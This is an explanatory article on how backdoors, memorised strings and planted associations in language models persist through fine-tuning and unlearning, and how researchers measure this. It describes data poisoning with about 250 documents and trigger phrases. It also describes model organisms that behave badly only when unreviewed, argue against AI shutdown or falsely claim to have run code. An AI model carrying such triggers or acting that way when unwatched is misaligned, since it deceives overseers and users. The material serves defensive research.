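# Persistence of rare or odd learned associations through fine-tuning and machine unlearning

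## What are rare or odd learned associations, and how few examples create them?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing, and most of what it learns comes from patterns that recur thousands or millions of times. But a model can also learn an association, or a link between a feature of the input and an output or behaviour, from a few hundred documents, and in some settings from a few dozen examples. The association may also be quite unlike anything else in the training data. Developers nearly always train a model further afterwards, on other data and for other purposes, and they sometimes try to delete particular things it has learned. Researchers want to know whether the association survives this further training and these attempts at deletion.

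Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to write normally until an invented keyword appears and then write gibberish. Given the opening words of a scientific introduction, their largest model continued with a fluent sentence about the dosage of immunosuppressant drugs. When the keyword followed the same opening words, the model produced unrelated symbols and word fragments from several languages.

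The keyword here is a trigger, an input feature that sets off an associated behaviour. A backdoor is an association that changes what a model does when the trigger is present and leaves it normal otherwise. Poisoned examples are training examples that teach an unwanted association, whether somebody planted them or they got into the data by accident, and clean data is training data that does not contain the association. Souly and colleagues planted their poisoned examples on purpose, so their models are "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can study it. Researchers who plant an association know when they introduced it, how many examples taught it and what to look for afterwards.

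### Four kinds of association

Producing gibberish on cue is a crude triggered behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a subtler example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question and the target answer agrees with the user. After training, if a user suggests that the capital of Peru is Quito, the model corrects this to Lima, but it agrees with the user if the phrase comes first. The attack success rate is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the associated behaviour appears, and it is close to 1.00 for a working backdoor. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stays at about 0.88, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das,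 Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) distinguish triggers made of specific tokens from triggers defined by meaning, where any question about a given politician, for example, brings out a slanted answer.

A memorised string is a simpler kind of association, a particular sequence of tokens that the model reproduces when given the beginning. It can arise without anyone planting it. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" when given snippets of the papers from which the phrase came. The earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. By their account, the phrase first appeared when two papers from the 1950s were digitised and "vegetative" in one column was joined to "electron" in the next. Decades later it turned up in Iranian papers, probably through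 a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Retraction Watch (2025) had reported the column-break explanation two months earlier as speculation by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers. That explanation remains an inference, as does the suggestion that the models learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped web pages, which Snoswell and colleagues reached by comparing what is known about different models' training data.

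They also got the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to produce the phrase, and they suggest that it may now be permanently embedded. That seems premature, because these are separate models, presumably trained on overlapping scrapes of the web, and each could have learned the phrase independently. Its recurrence across models is poor evidence on whether further training would remove it from any one of them.

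Unlike a string, an isolated fact, true or false, can affect what a model writes in other sentences. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) taught language models 1,320 short texts, one at a time, ranging from plain truths to randomly shuffled words. After learning a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also began to give vermilion as the colour of polluted water, sand and human skin.

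A chatbot can repeat a false fact without having learned it as an association. Smithsonian Magazine reported that ChatGPT might answer a description of sore, itchy eyes with "bixonimania", a disease that Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team had made up as a test. A chatbot could give this answer because it learned it in training or because it had just looked it up on a web page, and later training has something to erase only if the model learned it.

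The loosest kind of association ties a broad trait to a narrow cue. The model learns a manner or disposition under one specific condition and can show it in all sorts of answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unintended case. ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, which a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) switched on. The reward that OpenAI used to train this personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their goblin mentions. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, so the habit was not confined to its cue.

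When a model learns a trait under a particular system prompt, how far the trait spreads beyond that prompt seems to depend partly on what the model learned before. In the experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a first round of fine-tuning with no system prompt made such traits spread more widely.

### Rare and odd

An association is rare if few training examples contain it, and odd if it fits badly with the rest of the data. The population of an obscure village may occur twice in a training set without being odd. The gibberish backdoor is both rare and odd, whereas the goblins were odd but not rare, because a reward favoured them across most of the datasets in the audit.

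Sun and colleagues found a usable measure of oddness. Before training on a text, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the text's key word ("vermilion") in its context. After training, they computed a priming score, the average of

P_after(key word | prompt) / P_before(key word | prompt)

over prompts on the same theme that had no logical connection with the text, such as the one about polluted water. The same ratio on the original context is their memorisation score. Of the eight measurements that they took beforehand, the key word's probability had the most robust correlation with later priming. Below a probability of about 1 in 1,000 the new text bled into other answers; above it there was very little of this. The pattern held in three families of models (PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama). The doses were small, too: each text took the place of one example in a batch of eight for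 20 to 40 batches in a row. Priming measures how far a new association spreads just after the model has learned it, however, and a wide effect need not be a lasting one.

### How training writes an association into a model

An association can enter a model at any stage of training. In pre-training, which uses by far the most data, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. The later stages are called post-training. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's summary of its own procedure, which applies supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Preference training uses comparisons between answers to shift the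 model towards the kind that people, or another model standing in for them, judged better. The nonsense phrase from microscopy almost certainly entered during pre-training, and the goblins during reinforcement learning.

All the stages change the model by the same basic operation, the gradient update. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them. For a small batch of examples the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning the loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The program then works out how the loss would change with each parameter (the gradient) and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

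θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Many fine-tuning runs freeze the original parameters and train a much smaller set of added ones, called low-rank adapters.

The loss formula partly explains why a few odd examples can have a lasting effect. Each update raises the correct token's score by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. This factor is 0.05 if p was 0.95, but 0.999, about twenty times as large, if p was 0.001. Text that doesn't contain the trigger doesn't directly train the model's response to it, so such text can disturb the association only by changing parameters that the association uses.

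Some of those parameters also have other functions. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters that had learned during pre-training to switch language at a trigger. They compared the ten attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in controlling the output language in normal use. The two lists had three to six heads in common (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43). Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the backdoor uses existing language components instead of forming separate ones. If that holds more widely, deleting everything a trigger relies on would also damage the model's ordinary writing.

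### How few examples are enough

Earlier pre-training experiments assumed that poisoned documents would make up a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, larger models are harder to affect, because they train on more text and an attacker would soon need an unrealistic amount of poisoned text to reach the same percentage. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents at 100, 250 or 500, with gibberish following the keyword in each. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about twenty tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, to vary the clean data independently of model size. They trained each of the 24 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

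They measured success by perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as gibberish. On 300 test excerpts, they compared the perplexity of what the models wrote with and without the keyword. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor in any model. The 250 documents amounted to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

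The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the training data. The largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest and still learned the association. If anything, they needed slightly fewer examples. In charts published by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the effect appears after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter model and after 100 to 125 in the two largest. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution by clean data.

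Gibberish is an easy thing to teach, so it matters that the pattern reappeared with other behaviours. Souly and colleagues resumed the pre-training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again followed the number of poisoned examples seen. In fine-tuning they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and a hundredfold increase in the dataset, from 1,000 examples to 100,000, made little difference. The equation that they fitted to these runs was

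ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where ASR is the attack success rate, n the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this equation a success rate of one half takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that many other functions would fit the same range, so the equation is best read as a description of how weak the dependence on n is.

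The number of examples needed depends on the setting. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed for a success rate above 80% from 20 to 90, as one would expect if each example then changes the parameters less. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the trend continues in models with more than 13 billion parameters, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

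A larger gap is that Souly and colleagues did not put the 72 models through realistic post-training, so the figure of 250 applies only to acquiring a backdoor. In their smaller tests on other models, further training mostly weakened the backdoors.

### Three fates

Later training can leave an association untouched, so that the trigger still works or the string still comes out. It can also suppress the association, so that the behaviour no longer appears but the model still holds what produced it. The goblins are an example of suppression, though by a prompt rather than by training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause of the habit, and the goblins appeared again when employees tried the model in Codex, the company's programming tool. OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt, and also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for users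 who want the goblins. The model's parameters are the same with or without the instruction. Training can have a similar but less visible effect if it teaches the model to withhold a response without removing the association behind it.

An association has been removed when the model recovers the behaviour no more easily than a model trained from scratch without the examples that taught it. This is stricter than requiring the model to stop showing the behaviour, and a model's ordinary answers will look the same whether or not it meets the stricter standard.

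## How is persistence measured?

Researchers can check whether an association has survived by testing the model's behaviour, looking at the probabilities behind its answers, examining its internal computations, or training it further to see whether the behaviour comes back. Behavioural tests are the easiest to run because they only require prompting the model, but they also miss the most. Further training can reveal associations that no prompt has, but its results are easy to misread without a suitable comparison.

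### Behaviour

The basic behavioural measure is the attack success rate. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, define it as

ASR(π) = E_x[ 1[π(x_δ) = a*] ]

where π is the model, x_δ is a prompt x with the trigger added, and a* is the associated behaviour. The term 1[...] equals 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 if it doesn't, and E_x is the average over prompts. The false triggering rate is the same average over prompts without the trigger. Souly and colleagues report the complement of this rate as "clean accuracy". They also measure near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts containing a similar but different phrase on which the behaviour stays absent. If later training made an association spread to similar phrases, near-trigger accuracy would fall even if the attack success rate did not change.

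A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the original model's rate. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the prompt hinted at it, for example by claiming that a senior researcher at MIT had stated the answer. Their "exploit rate" is the share of questions on which a model switches to the hinted wrong answer, counting only questions it answers correctly without the hint. The open model GPT-OSS-20B already followed some hints before this training, so its rate started at 26.1% and rose to 70.3%. If the rate later fell back to 26%, it would have returned to its original level, and the remaining 26% would not be a remnant of the planted association.

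A success rate can also fall because the model has stopped working properly. When He and colleagues tried to train the habit out of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, one method reduced the exploit rate to 0.6%, but accuracy on questions with a hint also fell, from 42.9% in the original model to 0.7%. The low exploit rate therefore doesn't show that the method removed the habit.

Open-ended behaviour has no fixed answer to check against, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge it. He et al. built a second model organism by training GPT-OSS-20B on insecure computer code, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on general safety data and had three models judge the result. The judges rated 3.75%, 8.25% and 12.05% of its answers as misaligned, so a difference of a few percentage points between experiments with different judges may come only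 from the judges.

Even with perfect scoring, a result of zero leaves some uncertainty. Zhan and colleagues test each model on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without. Suppose that the behaviour appears on none of the 100 triggered prompts. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^100. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

so a true rate of about 3% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. The bound shrinks roughly as 3 divided by the number of prompts, and it would take about 3,000 prompts without a single success to bring it down to 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to a false triggering rate of zero.

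This sum assumes that the testers know the trigger. If they do not, they depend on meeting it by chance. When one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probability that 10,000 ordinary test prompts include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. A 95% chance of meeting it would take some three million prompts, and the behaviour would still have to appear, and be noticed, on one of the three or so that contained it on average.

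Even a tester who knows the trigger's wording may need to try it in different positions. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods that train a model to give the same answer with and without a misleading hint. When the hint came at the start of the prompt, as in training, every method removed at least 80% of the hint-following. When the same kind of hint came after the answer options, two of the methods removed only 14% to 28%. A test that kept the hint in its training position would have missed most of the hint-following that remained.

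### Likelihood

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, but its output shows only one token at each step. Suppose a model gives the correct next token of a memorised string a probability of 0.9. After further training, it gives that token 0.2 and the first word of a refusal 0.7. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, no longer produces the string. But a model that had never seen the string might give the correct token a probability of only 0.00001, so the token is still 20,000 times as likely as it would have been without the memorisation.

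Canaries make it possible to measure this kind of trace. A canary is a random string that researchers put into the training data to test whether the model memorises it. Because they chose it at random, they can list all the strings of the same form that they might have inserted and did not. They compute the model's loss on each one and sort the list, with the most probable string at rank 1. The score, which goes back to *The Secret Sharer* (2018), is

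exposure = log₂(number of candidate strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary that ends in a four-digit code has 10,000 candidates, so its maximum exposure is log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, when the true code has rank 1. At rank 100, its exposure is 13.3 − log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. At rank 5,000, the middle of the list, it is 1 bit, which is the median for codes that nobody inserted. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed to reach the code by working down the list. If further training moved the canary from rank 1 to rank 100, the model might never print it again, but 100 guesses would still find it, against about 5,000 on average without the model. The maximum depends on the number of candidates (19.9 bits for a million), so scores from tests with different lists are not directly comparable.

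*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure alongside generated answers because comparing likelihoods can show slight memorisation when generation shows none. But high exposure does not guarantee that the model will produce the string. Rank 1 means only that the canary is more probable than the other strings on the list, and greedy decoding may produce a continuation that is not on the list.

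Some strings are also easier to predict than others, whether or not the model has seen them. The code 1234 would probably rank high in any model trained on ordinary text. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* by training reference models without the canaries and subtracting those models' average loss on each string before ranking the strings.

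When a training example has no natural list of alternatives, researchers use membership inference, which tries to tell whether the example was in the training data. The simplest version guesses "yes" if the model's loss on the example falls below a threshold. Stronger versions set a separate threshold for each example by comparing models trained with and without it. Researchers often fix the false-positive rate, say at one in a thousand, and report the share of real training examples the method catches. This shows whether the method can identify some examples with confidence even if its average accuracy is poor.

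Jagielski and colleagues used such tests to define forgetting. A model has forgotten an example if, k training steps after the model last saw it, a given test succeeds at a rate no higher than a chosen threshold α. If half the examples tested were in the training data and half were not, α could be 50%, the rate for random guessing. To measure forgetting, they trained one model on ordinary data and another on the same data plus some added examples, then continued training both on the ordinary data alone. They repeatedly checked how well the test could tell the two models apart. By this measure, the image, speech and language models they tested forgot over time. The definition depends on the test, though, and a better test might still succeed after the first one fails.

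Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that membership inference estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, not whether the model holds a particular piece of knowledge. A model might have learned the same fact from other texts.

Likelihood can also measure triggered behaviour. Zhan and colleagues use the average of −log π(a* | x_δ), the loss on the associated response when the trigger is present. This loss can change even while the attack success rate stays at zero, but computing it requires an exact wording of the response. Reading the answer from the first output token alone is risky. Gupta and colleagues found that this answer disagreed with the one in the model's generated text on up to a fifth of prompts.

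### Internal traces

While a model processes a text, each layer produces numbers called activations and passes them to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict something about the text or the coming answer, such as whether the trigger is present. The simplest probes check whether a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold. If a probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about what it predicts.

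Detecting a trigger with a probe does not show that the information affects what the model does. A trigger is part of the input, so like any other phrase it will change the activations even of a model that never learned to respond to it. Later layers may also ignore the combination of activations that the probe detects. At a minimum, a comparison needs the same probe on a model that never had the association.

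A probe can fail to detect an association that the model still holds. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it resembles one never trained on chosen data. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs the model's activations on prompts about the unwanted subject. Probes on the resulting models do not reach high accuracy, yet people have extracted the supposedly deleted information with specially written prompts. A probe uses only the activations that a given prompt produces, and the parameters may hold information that the prompt does not elicit.

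Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by intervening in the computation. In activation patching, they run the model on a prompt with the hint or trigger, replace the activations of chosen components with those from a run without it, and see whether the answer changes. Gupta and colleagues patched a small group of attention heads that carry the influence of misleading hints. After consistency training, the models made fewer hint-induced errors, but patching these heads corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that remained, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. The training had evidently left the mechanism in use for those errors. This form of patching needs an input on which the behaviour still appears, so it is less useful when the success rate has fallen to zero.

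Tools of this kind are harder to use when nobody knows what to look for. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an automated investigator try to identify the behaviours. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best prompting tool. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best prompting tools, though some were useful on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. Persistence tests check for a known behaviour, so these results don't rule out using internal measures in them.

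### Reactivation tests

After trying to remove an association, researchers can run a reactivation test, in which they train the model further and check whether the behaviour returns. In their targeted test, He et al. train the model on data that teaches the unwanted behaviour, such as the original bad examples. In their unrelated test, they train it on other material, in this case 6,000 worked examples of reasoning.

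The two tests gave different results for GPT-OSS-20B. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers to hinted questions had cut its exploit rate from 70.3% to 5.9%. The unrelated test raised the rate to 11.1%, while the targeted test raised it to 7.5% after 500 bad examples and 35.5% after 2,000. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, report a sharper contrast in two models that had unlearned a form of deception. Ten training steps on examples of the deception, taken from questions the unlearning had not covered, brought it back on about 80% of test questions. After 100 steps on the models' own honest answers, it appeared on only 2.2% of test questions in one model and 5.8% in the other.

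Targeted data would teach a behaviour even to a model that had never had it, so the behaviour's rapid return doesn't show that the association was there all along. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 2,000 examples, four-fifths of them with a hint, were enough to take the original model from 26.1% to 70.3%. The later rise to 35.5% therefore doesn't establish that anything had survived, although the two training runs may have differed in their settings.

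The necessary control is a model that never had the association, given exactly the same further training. The quantity of interest is then the difference between the two increases:

excess return = (rate after − rate before) in the treated model − (rate after − rate before) in the control

If the treated model goes from 2% to 40% and the control from 0% to 38%, both gain 38 points, so the excess is zero and fresh learning explains the whole return. If the control reaches only 5%, something in the treated model has made the behaviour easier to learn. For a planted association, researchers can use as the control a copy of the model from before the planting or a twin trained without the poisoned examples. The strictest control is a retrained reference, a model built from scratch without the data in question, but this is usually too expensive for anything learned in pre-training.

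Tests that fine-tune on unrelated data also need a control. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned their treated models on harmless instructions for 125 steps, and hint-following rose in all of them. On the small model Gemma-2-2B-it, the four methods seemed to have lost between 19% and 45% of their improvement. But the same fine-tuning also raised hint-following in the original model, which had never had consistency training. After they subtracted that increase, the relapse of every Gemma model was within the variation between repeated runs. This comparison separated the general effect of fine-tuning from a failure of the repair, although the original model was not a control without the association, since it also followed hints.

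A treated model that relearns no faster than the control may still hold the association. Safety training can make a behaviour harder to learn without erasing what was there before, and this resistance may offset the faster relearning that a surviving association would cause. He and colleagues' second model organism suggests how large the resistance can be. They gave 18,000 examples of insecure code to the organism after its safety training and to what appears to be the original GPT-OSS-20B. According to one of the judges, misaligned answers rose from 3.75% to 17.12% in the safety-trained organism and from 1.12% to 31.50% in the original. Equal or slower relearning is therefore only weak evidence that the association has gone, although faster relearning than the control is good evidence that something remains.

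Deeb and Roger raise a related objection to counting the training steps that a model needs to recover lost knowledge. Without a reliable baseline, nobody can say whether a given number of steps means that the knowledge was hidden or that the model learned it again. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether an organisation was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the parameters after unlearning. The information is gone if

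I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the parameters would not be predictably different if the true answer had been different.

To estimate this, they divide the facts that a method was supposed to delete into two groups, T and V, chosen so that knowing one group does not help anyone guess the other. They retrain the model on T and test it on V. With the years of historical events, for example, training on the dates in four of the five portions should not teach a model the dates in the fifth. If the dates in V come back, they must still have been in the parameters. The score is

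recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

This approach allows much more retraining than an ordinary targeted test, since the retraining data does not contain the answers. For the unlearning methods in the study, the rate was at least 88% on facts from pre-training. The approach suits collections of separate facts, but it is hard to see how to apply it to a single backdoor, which has no independent second half to hold back.

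### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Targeted training can teach almost any behaviour if it changes enough of the model, which makes it harder to tell a model that already has an association from one that doesn't. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, therefore train only a small random fraction of the parameters. No model learns anything if they train too few parameters, and the difference between the two kinds of model largely disappears if they train them all.

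Five model organisms built from Qwen3-8B each misbehaved in a different way when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers, and behaved well otherwise. One endorsed faulty reasoning, one left out obvious risks, one argued against shutting down AI systems, one recommended short-term pleasures over better long-term choices, and one stopped partway through lists of tasks. Each had a control that behaved well under every system prompt. Ten prompting techniques, each tested on 100 answers per model, could not distinguish the organisms from their controls.

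Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 450 open examples of a behaviour, without the system prompt that triggered it, for 100 steps. They scored progress as

recovered elicitability = score when training a fraction p of the parameters / score when training all of them

With 5% of the parameters, each organism learned to show its hidden behaviour more strongly than its own control did. A reactivation test needs this comparison, and it worked without knowledge of the trigger.

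An auditor often has no such control, so Kane and colleagues also trained every organism on all five behaviours. Four organisms learned their own hidden behaviour fastest, coming close to the level that full fine-tuning produced. The exception was laziness, which all five models struggled to learn, including the one that already had it. They suspect the format is responsible, because the laziness examples involve working through lists while the others are ordinary prose. Compared with its own control, the lazy organism stood out most when they trained 10% to 50% of the parameters. Slow learning can therefore reflect a difficult task or an unsuitable fraction of trained parameters, so it does not show that a behaviour is absent.

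The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, using 200 examples that were only related to the hidden behaviours. Kane and colleagues had selected these seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly. A less artificial case is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which responds to certain prompts with false claims that it has run code. With 5% of the trainable parameters, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs.

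These experiments do not establish how often limited-parameter fine-tuning raises a false alarm or misses a hidden behaviour. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, so somebody must already suspect what to look for. Most of the planted behaviours were still fully active under their triggers, and nobody had tried to remove them, so the results do not show whether the method would also detect an association that safety training or unlearning had suppressed.

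| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, with false triggering rate and near-trigger accuracy | Behaviour that appears on tested prompts | Rare responses, unknown triggers, suppressed associations | Prompts and outputs; the trigger |
| Exposure | Raised probability of a canary, even if the model never prints it | Associations that are not strings with a known list of alternatives | Token probabilities; the canary |
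| Membership inference | Signs that a particular example was in the training data | Whether the model holds the same fact from other sources | Token probabilities; usually reference models |
| Probe | Information that is readable in the activations | Whether the model uses it; information that the prompt does not bring up | Activations; labelled examples |
| Activation patching | Components that cause the behaviour | Associations that no available prompt sets off | Ability to change activations |
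| Unrelated reactivation test | Behaviour that returns without new examples of it | Associations that this particular training does not revive | Ability to fine-tune; a control |
| Targeted reactivation test | Faster relearning than in a control | Associations masked by added resistance to relearning | Ability to fine-tune; bad examples; a control |
| Retraining on independent facts | Hidden facts that the retraining data could not have taught | Single associations that cannot be divided | Ability to fine-tune; many separate facts |
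| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Hidden behaviour, without knowledge of its trigger | Behaviours that are hard to learn; error rates unknown | Ability to fine-tune chosen parameters; examples of the behaviour; a control model or control behaviours |

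## Do memorised strings and facts fade as training continues?

A model usually becomes worse at reproducing a memorised string or fact when training continues without it, sometimes within a few thousand updates. An early example could steer the rest of training in a way that later data never corrects, leaving it detectable indefinitely, or the many later updates could outweigh its influence. In 2022, Jagielski and colleagues tested which effect was stronger and found that forgetting was.

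### Canaries that drop out of the data

Researchers trained a speech-recognition model for 50,000 steps on data that included canaries (strings planted to test memorisation), then continued training without them. For canaries that had appeared 20 times, average exposure fell from 14.0 bits to 5.6 in the first 10,000 steps after removal, which made them roughly 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was about 2 bits, only slightly above the level for strings the model had never seen.

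The language model in the same study had 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Its canaries all appeared in a single batch, some once and some up to 100 times, partway through one pass over a large collection of web text. Exposure rose only to 2 bits, which places a canary a quarter of the way down the list of candidates, and was back at the baseline of 1 within 10,000 steps. This is weaker evidence than the speech result because the model had memorised so little to begin with.

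Text that a language model has learned better also seems to fade. *Hubble* (2025) describes a suite of models built for studying memorisation, whose training data included some Wikipedia passages 256 times. The likelihood of those passages rose as the model was trained on more copies, peaked after the last copy, and then declined. Models trained on the inserted texts only early also remembered them less well at the end of training than models trained on them late.

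Memorised material fades much more slowly if some of the old data stays in the training mixture. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares the model Comma with DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on new data and a third of the original corpus. When prompted with openings from the original corpus, Comma copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from it in 13.6% of its outputs, and DFM Decoder did so in 11.4%.

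Repetition also slowed forgetting. When Jagielski and colleagues added examples to the training of an image classifier ten times each, membership inference took about 20,000 further steps to fall below 70% precision. For examples added once, it was below 70% within 200 steps. Examples also lasted longer if they were added shortly before a tenfold cut in the learning rate, because later updates were then about a tenth as large as the update made on the example. Fine-tuning often uses a lower learning rate than pre-training, so it may weaken memorised strings more slowly per step than further pre-training would.

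Jagielski et al. trace the forgetting to randomness in training. Someone who knew the whole dataset and the exact order of the batches could repeat the training with and without an example and see which result matched the model. Jagielski et al. did this with a small image classifier and could still tell, with 97% accuracy after 95 passes through the data, whether an early example had been included. The example had permanently changed the parameters, but an observer who does not know the order of the data cannot distinguish that change from the effects of shuffling the data differently.

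They also proved a version of this for a very simple learner that estimates the average of some data by gradient descent. Two copies start from the same point. One takes a step on an example v, the other on its opposite, −v, and both then continue on random samples. After k steps, the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of possible results (a measure of how easily one could tell them apart) is at most

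(2a / k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v

where a is the order of the divergence, a setting of the measure, and Σ is the covariance of the data, which describes its spread. Doubling the amount of later training halves the bound. The last factor is large if v is far outside the usual range, so the bound allows outliers to remain detectable for longer. That agrees with the image experiments, in which difficult examples faded more slowly than easy ones, but a proof about averages is only a source of intuition about neural networks.

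Forgetting has exceptions even in theory. Jagielski et al. constructed a dataset for k-means, a method that sorts points into groups, in which one outlier determines the grouping and no amount of further data reverses its effect.

The speech figures are also averages, so they could include a few canaries that hardly faded. If about a third of the canaries had stayed at 14 bits while the others fell to 1, the average would still have been 5.6. One person's phone number could therefore remain easy to guess even if most other numbers in the training data had become hard to guess.

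### Odd examples and rare ones

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found that later training treats odd examples differently from rare ones. They divided a dataset at random into two halves, A and B, trained a classifier on A until it got every example right, and then continued on B alone. The second-split forgetting time of an example in A is the earliest point in the second stage from which the model never classifies it correctly again:

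T = min { t : ŷ(s) ≠ y for every s ≥ t }

Here y is the label that the model learned, ŷ(s) is the model's prediction after it has made s passes through B, and T has no value if the model keeps the label to the end.

To create odd examples, the researchers gave random wrong labels to 10% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. During training on B, the classifier quickly lost the wrong labels from A but kept a large share of the correct ones throughout. Forgetting time was good at identifying the errors. A randomly chosen mislabelled picture was forgotten earlier than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one about 94% of the time, compared with between 58% and 90% for measures taken during the first stage. A language model that classified film reviews behaved similarly. One of the first reviews it forgot was "Lacks depth", which the dataset had labelled as positive.

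The experiment on rare examples used 20 broad categories of pictures, each with five subcategories of 32 to 500 examples. The classifier forgot examples from rare subcategories about as soon as those from common ones. In simulated data with only a handful of examples from each rare group, the model forgot the rare examples, but slowly. An analysis of a simple linear model predicts that rare examples will be forgotten if training on B continues long enough.

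The difference probably arises because B contains many correctly labelled pictures that resemble a mislabelled one in A, and training on each of them pushes the prediction back towards the right class. A rare but valid example has few close neighbours in B, and those agree with it. If this explanation is right, a false claim about a famous city should fade faster than a false claim about a village that no later text mentions. A random string is odd because it is very improbable, but no later text contradicts it. The quick loss of mislabelled pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model will lose every odd association quickly.

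Jagielski and colleagues observed that difficult examples fade more slowly, which is compatible with this. Their difficult pictures presumably had correct labels. They also tested whether membership inference could still detect a picture, whereas Maini and colleagues tested whether the model still gave the label it had learned.

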